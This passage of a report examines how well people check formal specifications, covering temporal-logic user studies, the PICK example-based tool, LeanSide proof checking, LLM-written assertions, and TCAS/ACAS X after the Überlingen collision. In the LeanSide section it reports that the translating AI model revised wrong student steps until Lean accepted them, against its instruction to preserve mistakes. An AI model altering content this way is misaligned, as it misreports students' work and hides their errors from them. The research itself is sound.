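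Even after the experiment, *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes temporal logics as "compact and interpretable", but it also warns that expressing intended behaviour in them is error-prone, especially for non-experts. These statements can both be true if "interpretable" means only that an exact translation exists, which is a much weaker property than a warehouse manager needs to judge whether a robot's rules are safe.

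### Asking people to draw the robot's path

Reviewers might do better if they had to try a rule out before judging it. A follow-up study by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu (2024), also titled *STL*, tested this with 55 adults, using active learning, a teaching method in which people learn by doing. In the study's game, the robot wins by reaching a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of any of its opponents, which don't move. Each person judged ten rules as valid or invalid. The rules had 43 to 97 symbols, more than those in the 2023 experiment.

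In the two active learning groups, people had to draw paths on the map before they could answer. They needed three paths that obeyed the rule and won to call it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost to call it invalid. In the group with feedback, software rejected any path that broke the rule. After three failures in a row, people in that group could give up and guess, but the guess counted as wrong. The control group just read the rule and answered, although everyone had scratch paper.

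| Group | Correct | Average time | People who gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes | 4 of 17 |
| Active learning, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes | 3 of 18 |
| Active learning with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes | 1 of 16 |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time taken, though the groups were too small to rule out a benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the feedback group's improvement over the control group runs from about −6 to +16 percentage points, and a 16-point improvement might be worth 20 minutes of a reviewer's time.

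The scores and times leave out the eight people who gave up. Hurley and colleagues identified them after the experiment from signs such as very short times and nonsensical paths. The time cut-off was an average of one minute per question in the control group and two minutes in the others, and this difference slightly widens the gap in time between them. The exclusions make sense for studying whether the method works when people use it. But the people who gave up also matter for a safety argument, because an employer can't delete the approvals of reviewers who rushed.

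The paths people drew suggest why drawing them helped so little. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to obey. But when a rule was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right answers to come with paths that obeyed it. Someone could understand the rule, draw three winning paths that obeyed it, and conclude that it was valid because they never drew a fourth path that lost. Some people correctly rejected an invalid rule, but did so because of a losing path that the rule did not allow.

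One participant imagined that the robot was trying to get tagged, and checked whether the rule could stop it. This is a good strategy because it turns a vague question about safety into a search for a counterexample. In the flag game above, a reviewer who imagined a robot trying to lose would probably notice that it could stay where the flag was. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers.

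### Why the two scores cannot be compared

The rise from 45% to 65% is not evidence of progress. The first experiment offered three possible answers and the second offered two, so the score expected from guessing rose from about 33% to 50%. The experiments also used different rules and games, and only the second excluded people who gave up.

The second experiment also found no significant effect of a rule's validity on accuracy, so it did not reproduce the affirmation bias. There are several possible reasons. People no longer had to say what was wrong with an invalid rule. In the active learning groups, approving a rule took three paths and rejecting it took one, which may have made rejection more attractive. Each person also made only 10 judgements instead of 30, so there was less data to detect a difference. The bias may also be weaker than it looked in 2023.

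The other evidence for this bias is mixed. Siu and colleagues cite experiments from the 1990s in which computer scientists trained in Z, a language for specifying software, also tended to affirm what they read. They then reanalysed data from a study in which LTL users judged whether a formula was true of a particular sequence of events. The users were mostly right, but in one of three groups, right answers did not significantly outnumber wrong ones when the formula and the sequence didn't match. This is only weak evidence of the bias, because a significant result in one condition and a nonsignificant one in another do not show that the two conditions differ.

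### What trained users get wrong

The reanalysed data came from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022). The project began after a research talk on robot planning in which the speaker explained LTL incorrectly, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team surveyed students in an applied logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. For a follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed more students and the attendees of an expert symposium. Some of the follow-up questions were about a version of LTL for sequences that end.

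| Group | Wrong when describing a formula in English | Wrong when writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| Embedded systems students, 2022 (second survey) | 39% | 63% |
| UK students on an agents course, 2023 | 16% | 21% |
| Symposium attendees and colleagues, 2023 | 20% | 34% |

The questions differed between surveys, so the groups are hard to rank. But in every group, writing formulas was harder than reading them. Checking a formula against a single example was easier still. The symposium group got 8% of those questions wrong and the UK students about 2%.

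Many of the errors follow a pattern. When people wrote formulas, the most common error was leaving out "always". For example, an engineer who wants an alarm to sound whenever the robot is inside the zone might write inside → alarm instead of G(inside → alarm), where G means "always" and the arrow means "if … then". Without the G, the formula applies only to the first moment. A robot that starts outside the zone therefore satisfies it, even if it later drives through the zone without sounding the alarm. A program that checks the robot against this formula would report no problem.

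"Until" causes trouble because it means different things in everyday English. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) compares a robot that won't leave its dock until its battery is full with a robot whose motor is on until it reaches its destination. Most people would expect the second robot's motor to stop on arrival, but the formula `on U destination`, where U stands for "until", allows it to keep running. U also requires the awaited event to happen. About half of the logic students surveyed in 2021 missed this requirement, and so would accept that a robot sitting in its dock forever with a flat battery satisfies `docked U charged`.

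Experts also misread "eventually". Asked to write that a red light is on in exactly one state, some people wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which means "eventually the light is red, and from the next moment on it is never red". This formula allows the light to flash ten times before it goes off for good, because "eventually" can refer to any red moment. They seem to have assumed that it refers to the first. Two formal methods researchers made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

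Training can address errors like these. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor in which each wrong answer corresponds to a known misconception. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. The missing "always" accounted for 29% of the errors. The tutor drills people in what a formula means, but many of Hurley's participants already showed that skill by drawing correct paths and still approved the wrong rule.

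### How far the results apply to real reviews

These experiments differed greatly from real reviews, which could be harder in some ways and easier in others. The MIT tasks used small grids, opponents that never moved and short rules, which Siu described to MIT News as "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". Real reviews should be harder in those respects. But most participants were members of the public who were introduced to the game and the notation in a single session and lost nothing by approving a bad rule. A warehouse manager knows the building, can ask a colleague and may have a week to decide. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their error rates to real robots.

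In practice, engineers also have tools for checking formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) turns a standard's dangerous driving situations into STL. For that work, researchers with backgrounds in logic used a debugger that shows examples of what a formula allows, and they found it useful for bringing their draft formulas closer to what they meant. This supports the view that experts misjudge formulas at first, and it also suggests that they can correct many of the errors if they can test their formulas. Greenman's survey participants mostly had no such help. But the survey paper warns that a tool will not expose a mistake that the formula and the system share.

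The MIT experiments asked people to foresee every consequence of a rule. That standard is right for safety review, though another objection to the experiments is that it is too demanding. People who only want a rough idea of what a robot does can manage with less. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used an interface to build temporal logic queries about an agent's behaviour. They mostly understood the queries and the results, though some had trouble with constraints. Their task was to describe behaviour that they wanted to see, whereas a safety reviewer has to rule out behaviour that nobody has thought of.

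A stronger criticism is that a computer could have done the task. Hurley and colleagues concede that checking whether a rule leads to a win can be framed as verification, but they needed a goal that software could check so that they could mark the answers. In the flag game, a model checker would find the losing path immediately if somebody had specified that the flag must come home after the robot picks it up. But the faulty rule came from leaving out that condition. People are still needed for goals that nobody has written down, such as keeping the fire door clear, and no experiment with an answer key can test those directly. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people struggle with a goal as simple as winning, they will probably struggle more with vaguer ones. This seems likely for novices, but less certain for people who know the workplace well.

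The problem also arises outside temporal logic. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) asked people to specify how objects should be arranged, using a formal language for spatial relations. Participants tended to disagree that their specifications captured what they intended. Specifications that software inferred from their demonstrations scored between 0.74 and 1 on each of 12 reference formulas, while those people wrote themselves scored between 0 and 0.86.

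Language models can now write the formulas, the step that Greenman's participants found hardest, but people still have to check the result. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) calls evaluation by non-experts a central challenge, because a formula can be grammatically correct and still not mean what the requirement meant. A reviewer who tends to approve whatever looks reasonable is likely to miss this kind of error. One response is to stop showing people the formula. In PICK, a method that Prasad and colleagues presented in March 2026, people only say which example behaviours are acceptable, and software eliminates the candidate formulas that conflict with their answers.

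## Interfaces for checking formal statements through examples and plain language

People who can't read a formula may still recognise a robot path they don't want, or a sentence that doesn't match what they meant. Several tools therefore show people examples or ordinary sentences and use software to handle the logic. In user studies, well-chosen examples helped people find the right formula, although many still ended up with a wrong one. The evidence for plain-language explanations is more mixed. Both approaches depend on a translation between ordinary language and logic, and if the translation is wrong, people can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct proof.

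### How PICK turns judgements about examples into votes

Suppose the warehouse manager asks an AI model for a formula that makes an alarm sound whenever the robot is inside the zone. Most tools would return a single formula. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026), Prasad, Austen and colleagues describe how PICK collects several candidates, usually about four. It does this because a request in English can be ambiguous, and an AI model may have picked up people's misconceptions about logic.

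Two of the candidates might be G(inside → alarm) and inside → alarm, which lacks the "always" operator G. PICK computes a sequence of events that one candidate allows and the other forbids, such as a robot that starts outside the zone and later drives in without setting off the alarm. The manager rejects this sequence, without needing to know what G means, and the rejection counts against the candidate that allows it.

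When the user accepts an example, every candidate that allows it gets an upvote, and every candidate that forbids it gets a downvote. When the user rejects an example, the candidates that allow it get a downvote, but those that forbid it get nothing, because otherwise a candidate could win just because the user disliked all the others. Users can also answer "unsure", which changes no votes. Two downvotes eliminate a candidate, and the last one left needs at least one upvote to win. In pilot studies, a single downvote eliminated a candidate, but this left many participants with no candidates.

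In an example from the paper, a user asks an AI model for a regular expression (a pattern that describes which strings of characters are acceptable) for Unix file paths. The model supplies four candidates, R1 to R4.

| Example | User's answer | Candidates that match it | Upvotes for R1, R2, R3, R4 | Downvotes for R1, R2, R3, R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /a/a | Accept | R1, R4 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
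| ../a/ | Accept | R2, R4 | 1, 1, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 2, 0 |
| /a | Accept | R1, R4 | 2, 1, 0, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| // | Reject | R1 | 2, 1, 0, 3 | 2, 2, 3, 0 |

R3 is eliminated after the second example, R2 after the third and R1 after the fourth, leaving R4 as the result. PICK keeps counting votes for eliminated candidates because users can go back and change an answer, which may restore a candidate. The user's last answer is debatable, since most Unix systems treat // as the top-level directory. If the user had accepted //, R1 would not have been eliminated. PICK finds the candidate that best fits the user's judgements, including any mistaken ones.

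Sometimes the user's answers rule out every candidate. The user may have misjudged an example, the AI model may not have produced a correct candidate, or the user may not have a consistent idea of what they want. If the user misjudged an example, they can find the mistake in the list of past answers, which is only a minor interruption. In the other two cases, the empty result keeps them from adopting a formula that doesn't match their intentions, as they easily could have if the model had offered only one. The user can then reword the request, and PICK applies the earlier answers to the new candidates.

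PICK looks for examples on which the candidates differ, so it may never reveal a mistake that they all share. If all four candidates for the robot's route let it park in front of the fire door, the manager may never see an example of the robot parked there. Prasad and colleagues suggest that users in critical settings keep going once only one candidate is left, judging more examples that it allows or forbids. These examples might reveal a shared mistake, but PICK has no way to target ones that involve the fire door.

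The method also needs examples that people can judge at a glance. The team left out database queries partly because a user would have to check each result against the underlying tables. A robot's path on a map is probably easier to judge, at least if it is short.

### How much PICK helped

The regular-expression study recruited people with programming experience through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. A control group of 50 saw the candidates and chose one, said none was right, or said they were unsure. Another 50 used PICK with the candidates visible, and 50 more used it with them hidden. A study of access-control policies (rules about who may view or change what) had the same three conditions. In all the studies, a candidate needed four upvotes to win.

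The table shows the percentage of people who got each problem right. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference from the control group.

| Problem | Control | PICK, candidates visible | PICK, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of a's and b's with b in every even position | 22% | 60%† | 72%† |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% | 84%† |
| Calendar dates (no candidate was right) | 26% | 70%† | 66%† |
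| Names of variables | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy for accounting documents | 40% | 66%† | 70%† |
| Policy for a gradebook | 46% | 68%† | 66% |
| Policy for firewalls and servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

PICK helped most where people had missed a detail in a pattern that looked right. On the problem about a's and b's, 19 people in the control group chose a pattern that matches only words with an even number of letters, which wrongly excludes "aba". On the dates problem, 19 choices were for a pattern that accepts 31 April and rejects 31 January. Most people would notice either mistake in an example. Experience with regular expressions didn't prevent these errors. None of the 13 people in the control group who used them regularly got both problems right.

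The benefit was less clear elsewhere. For variable names, the improvement was 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −11 to +27, so PICK could have made a large difference or none. Hiding the candidates made no significant difference on any problem.

The result for dates may also overstate how well the tool works. Since no candidate was right, anyone who eliminated them all was scored as correct, including people who did so by mistake. In the access-control study, where a right policy was always available, people using PICK were two to four times as likely as the control group to eliminate every policy. The team had not planned this comparison and did not test it for significance. For a safety review, ending with no policy is still better than approving a subtly wrong one, because the reviewer knows there is more work to do.

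For temporal logic, Prasad and colleagues took three problems from the two surveys by Greenman's team and used the formulas that people trained in LTL had written there as PICK's candidates. Fifty online participants, who needed no knowledge of LTL, then judged examples without seeing the formulas. They got 56% of the problems right. The trained people in the two surveys, whose task was to write formulas rather than judge examples, got 43% and 44% right.

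The only significant advantage was on one problem, which asked for a red light to be on in exactly one state. The combined results for the three problems ruled out the novices being more than 10 percentage points worse than the trained people, though the novices still got 44% of the problems wrong. But the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while PICK's candidates always included the right one. The study therefore shows that recognising examples can make up for a lack of training, provided the AI model has already found the right formula.

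The number of examples stayed manageable. People who reached the right formula judged a median of 8 examples with three candidate formulas, 16 with seven and 14 with nine. The team didn't report how long this took, because online participants may do other things during a study.

### Explained counterexamples at Bosch

Before AI models could write formulas reliably, researchers tried to make the output of verification software easier to read. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), an early example, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues tested explanations of this output with engineers at Bosch, the German engineering company. The engineers had to find conflicts between a system's specification and those of its components. In a survey of 41 engineers, 30 said that identifying inconsistent specifications was at least slightly hard, and 18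 said the same of understanding formal notation.

When a model checker finds a conflict between specifications, it returns a long formula that fails and a counterexample, which lists the values of the system's variables in each state. The engineer then has to work out which part of the formula caused the failure. The explanation software extracts the conflicting specifications, rewrites them in structured English and names the components they belong to. It also highlights the state where the error occurs. In a steering system, for example, it highlighted a state in which the main channel was "Passive" when it should have been "Master".

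In a test, thirteen of the engineers first analysed an airbag system using the model checker's raw output, in which the researchers had highlighted the conflicting specifications to make the comparison fairer. They then watched a video about the explanation software and used the software to analyse an electronic power steering system.

| Result | Raw output, airbag | Explained output, power steering |
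|---|---|---|
| Identified all the conflicting components | 8 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Identified all the conflicting specifications | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Gave the correct behaviour for the faulty state | 4 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Said that they had understood the output | 6 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

With the explanations, 11 engineers also gave the right reason for the conflict, and nine proposed a suitable fix. All 13, including those who couldn't fix this problem, agreed that the approach made them more confident that they understood such problems. Two said that finding a fix was still hard.

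The improvement is hard to attribute to the explanations. Everyone did the tasks in the same order and there was no control group, so practice may have helped. Practice is less likely to explain the whole improvement, because the power steering system was harder than the airbag, with only five engineers rating it as not difficult, compared with 11 for the airbag. However, the explanation also printed the conflicting specifications, so engineers could identify them largely by reading it. The confidence questions also differed, asking whether the output made engineers confident after the airbag task and whether the approach made them more confident after the steering task.

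### Plain-language comments on AI-written specifications

Later findings on plain language are less encouraging. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman and Murali report a controlled experiment with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw up to ten functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and had to decide whether the assertion was correct. An assertion is a small formal specification, a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result.

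The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 in both cases. For example, one function returns the elements that two lists share, without duplicates. An incorrect assertion for it looked plausible but failed if the first list contained the same element twice. Only 10% of the people who saw it noticed a problem, while 92% accepted the correct version.

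This resembles the affirmation bias in the first MIT experiment, but signal detection theory suggests that bias was only part of the problem. If rejecting an incorrect assertion counts as a hit, the hit rate is 0.49 and the false-alarm rate is 0.26, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a bias (c) of about 0.3. Without any bias, the same programmers would still have caught only about 62% of the incorrect assertions and rejected about 38% of the correct ones, so they mainly needed a better way to tell the two apart. Experience with programming, assertions or AI models did not predict who did better.

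Some assertions came with an AI-written comment that described them in plain language. Kaufman and Murali preregistered a prediction that comments would help, but they found no significant benefit, even from comments that matched the assertion exactly. Vague comments, which left out one of the assertion's conditions, led to significantly lower accuracy than exact ones. Vague comments also made people more confident than no comment did (4.25 versus 3.99).

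These results may differ from the Bosch results because the explanations contained different information. The Bosch software pointed to and explained a conflict that a model checker had already found, while the comments only restated an assertion that might be wrong. Even a perfect paraphrase of a wrong assertion misdescribes the function, so the reader has to find the error without help.

A follow-up in which ten programmers thought aloud suggests that examples could be more useful when people don't already suspect a problem. In 18 of the 29 instances where participants judged an assertion to be wrong, they had worked through a case that made it fail. But in 14 of those 18, they already suspected a problem and were using the case to confirm it. People who suspect nothing may never look for such a case. PICK supplies the examples itself, so users don't need to be suspicious first.

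One limit of the experiment is that its assertions came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Newer models make fewer errors, but people may not find the remaining ones more easily. The functions were also short, and the programmers had not written them or asked for the assertions. Someone who knows what they want from a program may do better.

Asking people how good a specification seems cannot replace such a test. *SpecSyn* (2026) presents a system that generates specifications for C programs. In its user study, participants who had studied the relevant verification software rated specifications from several sources without knowing which source each came from. They rated SpecSyn's about as highly as the reference specifications. This suggests that SpecSyn's specifications are readable, but people may give high ratings to specifications with errors they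 haven't noticed.

### Checking students' proofs with LeanSide

Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) designed *LeanSide* for university students who write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A student types a proof or uploads a photo of it. AI models divide it into small steps, write each step as a statement in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and then try to prove each statement. Another model translates the Lean statements back into English, and the student sees them next to the original steps and can compare the two. Verified steps turn green, and the others come with an error message.

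The model that translates back into English receives the Lean code and its error messages, but not the student's proof. If the first translation changed the meaning of a step, the English version should therefore show the change.

Guo and colleagues introduced LeanSide in a linear algebra course over 13 weeks and analysed 23 individual two-hour sessions. None of the students knew enough Lean to write a proof in it. They spent 90 minutes writing and revising proofs while thinking aloud, and were then interviewed. Before each check, they rated their confidence in the proof from 1 to 5. Afterwards, they told the researchers whether each translation represented what they had meant and whether the feedback was accurate. Experts on the course later made the same judgements. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether students would have made more progress with a chatbot or a human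 tutor.

About 59% of the 87 rounds of revision led to progress, and 29% left students stuck or sent them in the wrong direction. In the remaining rounds, students submitted the same proof again or added detail to help the software. Students most often got stuck because the feedback was accurate but hard to understand, which happened in 16 cases. Lean needs much smaller steps than people normally write, so its error messages often concerned details the student had never considered. The experts judged that only 61 of 97 messages about individual steps explained the mistake as a person would.

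In another seven cases, students had no overall strategy. LeanSide could show them when a step was valid, but not whether it helped the proof. One student listed several known facts and got a message about a "conjugate transpose", an operation on complex numbers, in a course that used only real ones. The student submitted the same text again and got a useful hint. In the last two cases, students misread an error message or followed one that was wrong.

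LeanSide also marked 11 of 56 completely correct proofs as containing an error and four more as incomplete. Students usually recognised these false alarms, often because the disputed step directly applied a theorem from class. They agreed with the experts on 99% of the inaccurate feedback.

### What raised students' confidence

A "verified" mark on a whole proof did not immediately make doubtful students more confident. One student, who had rated their confidence as 2 out of 5, was at first only surprised to see that the proof was correct. Their confidence rose after they checked that each translated step matched what they meant and read a note that supplied the missing detail in the step they doubted. Several others described the same process. This response is sensible because the mark applies to the Lean proof, and students can connect that proof to their own only by comparing the two.

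The finding comes from interviews and comments, and Guo and colleagues give no figure for the average change in confidence. The researchers asked the students about the translations after every check. Students working alone would probably compare the translations less often, so they might rely more on the mark.

The students' use of the interface provides some evidence of this. They paid more attention to steps with error messages than to green ones. Before submitting an assignment, they had to click "this is what I meant" or "not what I meant" for every step, but most waited until all the errors were gone. By then, a wrong translation of an early step could already have caused misleading errors in later ones. Asking for confirmation after every check would catch the problem sooner. Guo and colleagues decided against it because even faithful translations often differ in wording from the original,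 and comparing them every time would be tedious.

Twenty of the 23 students said that the Lean code itself gave them no information they needed, although they liked knowing that it existed. The other three learned something from the comments in the code. Two of them found that LeanSide had verified a step, but not for the reason they had in mind. One step was trivially true because both sides came to zero. For the other, the software had used the final conclusion to prove a step on the way to it.

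### When the translation changes the meaning

LeanSide's translations were usually faithful, but less often when the student's step was wrong. The experts found that the software changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). Automatic repair was a common cause, accounting for 12 cases. If a student forgot to transpose a matrix, for example, the sizes of two matrices might not match, and Lean could not process the statement. The software then revised the statement until Lean accepted it, which removed the student's mistake. This happened even though the model was instructed to preserve the student's meaning, including any mistakes.

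Lean was far more reliable than the translation, which accounted for most of the risk of a false approval. Among faithfully translated steps, LeanSide approved only one that was wrong, because it had classified the step as a repetition of a known fact and never checked it. Students recognised 83% of the unfaithful translations, so roughly 3% of incorrect steps (19% × 17%) would change meaning in translation without the student noticing.

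Showing people the English translation helped. In 11 rounds of revision, students discovered their own mistake because the translation had corrected it. But in three cases they overlooked a changed meaning, usually because the step was green, and they made no progress in the next revision.

AI-written software specifications have a related problem. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues gave AI models a requirement in English and a C program that might or might not meet it, and asked for a formal specification. They used 1,403 programs from programming contests, 903 of them wrong. Verification of a wrong program should fail if the specification matches the requirement.

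Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list but always returns the first. It would still pass verification if the specification were too weak, requiring only some number from the list, or if the specification copied the fault by requiring the first number. Wang and colleagues found both kinds of error, and more elaborate prompts did not fully prevent them. The formal specifications were also worse at predicting whether a program met its requirement than an AI model reasoning about the program in ordinary language.

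A high rate of successful proofs is weak evidence that the specifications are right. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), two AI models wrote specifications and proof hints for 110 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. All but two passed verification. However, *AfterVibe* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which specifications that Dafny's verifier had accepted often had the wrong meaning.

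An imperfect specification can still be useful. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), AI-written conditions on the results of Java functions caught one in eight real bugs in a standard collection. Such conditions would be a valuable addition to testing, but passing them would be weak evidence that the software is safe.

Concrete examples are again one of the better ways to find errors. In the Dafny study, tests with known inputs and outputs exposed every defect in the specifications, although a few required extra tests that were supposed to fail. *AfterVibe* also cites a benchmark in which running specifications on examples caught errors that AI judges had missed. Both results depend on having suitable examples, and *VerusEval* (2026) points out that examples cover only the behaviour somebody has sampled. If the warehouse manager approves 20 example routes and none ends at the fire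 door, the manager still doesn't know whether the rule lets the robot park there.

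## Aircraft collision warnings and how pilots respond

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a last defence against mid-air collisions. It may call for a manoeuvre less than 40 seconds before two aircraft meet, and on most aircraft the pilot has to fly it. The design assumes that the pilot starts to respond within 5 seconds and then changes the aircraft's vertical speed at or above a set rate. In European radar recordings, pilots appear to meet this standard in a little over half of cases, and in only about a third when the instruction is to climb or descend. Mathematical proofs about the next system, ACAS X, also depend on how the pilot flies the manoeuvre.

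### How TCAS and ACAS X choose an advisory

TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radio devices that report an aircraft's identity and altitude. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic"), which prompts the crew to look for it. If a collision still seems possible, TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), such as "climb, climb" or "level off, level off". Resolution advisories concern only vertical speed and never call for a turn. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one issues an instruction to climb and the other to descend. TCAS reassesses the situation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory.

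Many advisories concern aircraft that were never going to collide. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, describe a common case in busy European airspace, in which one aircraft climbs fast towards an assigned altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft. TCAS calculates the risk from how fast the two are converging and does not account for the planned level-off, so it issues a "level off" advisory even though the controller has separated them correctly.

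ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed, instead chooses advisories using a table of scores calculated in advance. Engineers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. The model deducts many points for a near-collision and a few for an advisory. A computer works backwards from the end of the encounter to calculate the expected score of every advisory in every state, and stores the results in the table. In flight, ACAS X looks up the current state, interpolates between the nearest entries and picks the action with the best score. It has 16 advisories to choose from, and it stays silent if none would reduce the risk enough to justify its penalty.

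### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had a working traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) and had been flying at 36,000 feet under Zurich air traffic control. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the final minute from flight recorders, radar and radio.

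| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | | The controller begins an instruction to descend |
| 36 | Advisory to descend; the crew starts down about 2 seconds later | Advisory to climb; the crew is already starting to descend |
| 29 | | The controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | Advisory to increase the descent | |
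| 13 | The crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not notice | |
| 8 | | Advisory to increase the climb |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was "guiding us down". The copilot questioned the descent again, but nobody in the cockpit said that TCAS had priority. The wording of the crew's operations manual put air traffic control first in avoiding collisions. BFU found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

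The controller didn't know that he was contradicting TCAS, which had no automatic link to the ground. He was covering two workstations alone while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual collision alert on his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach him by phone.

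The states involved disagreed about some of the causes. Switzerland's statement, in the appendices beginning with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, cites a simulation in which the aircraft would have stayed safely apart if both crews had accurately followed their first advisories. Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew could not follow theirs because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had just reported traffic above them. He had also reported that traffic as being on the wrong side of the aircraft.

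The BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so is too dangerous. IATA, the international airline association, now instructs crews to tell the controller immediately about any advisory that departs from their clearance.

Engineers also made TCAS less dependent on both crews complying. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), version 7.0 could fail to reverse an advisory when two aircraft moved up or down together within 100 feet of each other. Version 7.1 detects that one aircraft isn't responding correctly and reverses the advisory for the other, if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 remain before the closest approach. At Überlingen, the first advisories came 36 seconds before the collision, which would have left time for such a reversal.

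### What the ACAS X proofs guarantee

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The protected zone around each aircraft is shaped like a hockey puck, and the proofs are about keeping other aircraft out of it.

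Checking the ACAS X table directly is not feasible because it divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, which would give at least half a trillion cases. Researchers instead describe a safe region for each advisory, a set of positions and speeds from which they can prove that no permitted way of following the advisory leads to a near-collision. The guarantee applies if ACAS X issues an advisory while the aircraft is inside that advisory's safe region. The safe regions are formulas with symbols for quantities such as the pilot's acceleration, so they can be reused when a new version of ACAS X changes the values of those quantities.

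The ACAS X specification models a pilot's response as a delay followed by a vertical acceleration. For a first advisory, the pilot waits at most 5 seconds and then accelerates at g/4 or more, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a strengthened advisory, the limits are 3 seconds and g/3. A pilot who accelerates harder or climbs faster than the advisory requires is still following it.

Earlier proofs assumed that the other aircraft, called the intruder, flew in a straight line at constant speed. That assumption would have failed at Überlingen, because both aircraft descended. The Boeing descended 1,110 feet between the advisory and the collision, which would have been ample if the Tupolev had stayed level, but the Tupolev descended by the same amount.

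Cleaveland and colleagues drop the straight-line assumption by treating the encounter as a hybrid game, in which two players make separate choices while their aircraft move continuously. Their theorems have the form

P → [α]Q

This means that from any starting state that satisfies P, the pilot of the protected aircraft has a strategy for the game α that ensures Q, the absence of a near-collision. In each round, ACAS X issues an advisory that is safe in the current state, the pilot chooses a vertical acceleration, and the intruder then chooses its own. Both aircraft fly on for some time before the next round. The game covers a hostile intruder as well as one whose confused pilot happens to make the worst possible choice.

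The theorem still assumes that the intruder's vertical acceleration stays below a known limit and that the protected aircraft can outmanoeuvre it, because no strategy can escape a strictly more agile intruder. It also assumes that the protected aircraft starts in a region that is safe for at least one advisory. Only one of the models lets the intruder change its horizontal course, and only to a limited extent. The theorem shows that a suitable manoeuvre exists, but safety still depends on the pilot flying it.

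### What a slow or weak response costs

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, 25 seconds from their closest approach, and one crew receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. With a quarter of gravity, about 8.04 feet per second squared, the aircraft needs 25 / 8.04 = 3.1 seconds to reach that rate. If v is the required rate, a the acceleration, T the time to closest approach and d the pilot's delay, the height gained is

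v × (T − d) − v² / (2a)

With a 5-second delay, this is 25 × 20 − 39 = 461 feet. With a 10-second delay, it is 25 × 15 − 39 = 336 feet. Each extra second of delay reduces the distance by 25 feet.

| What the crews do | Vertical separation at closest approach |
|---|---|
| One climbs after 5 seconds, the other stays level | 461 feet |
| One climbs after 10 seconds, the other stays level | 336 feet |
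| One climbs after 5 seconds but only at 500 feet per minute, the other stays level | 162 feet |
| Neither responds | 0 feet |
| One climbs and the other descends, both after 5 seconds | 922 feet |
| Both climb in the same way | 0 feet |

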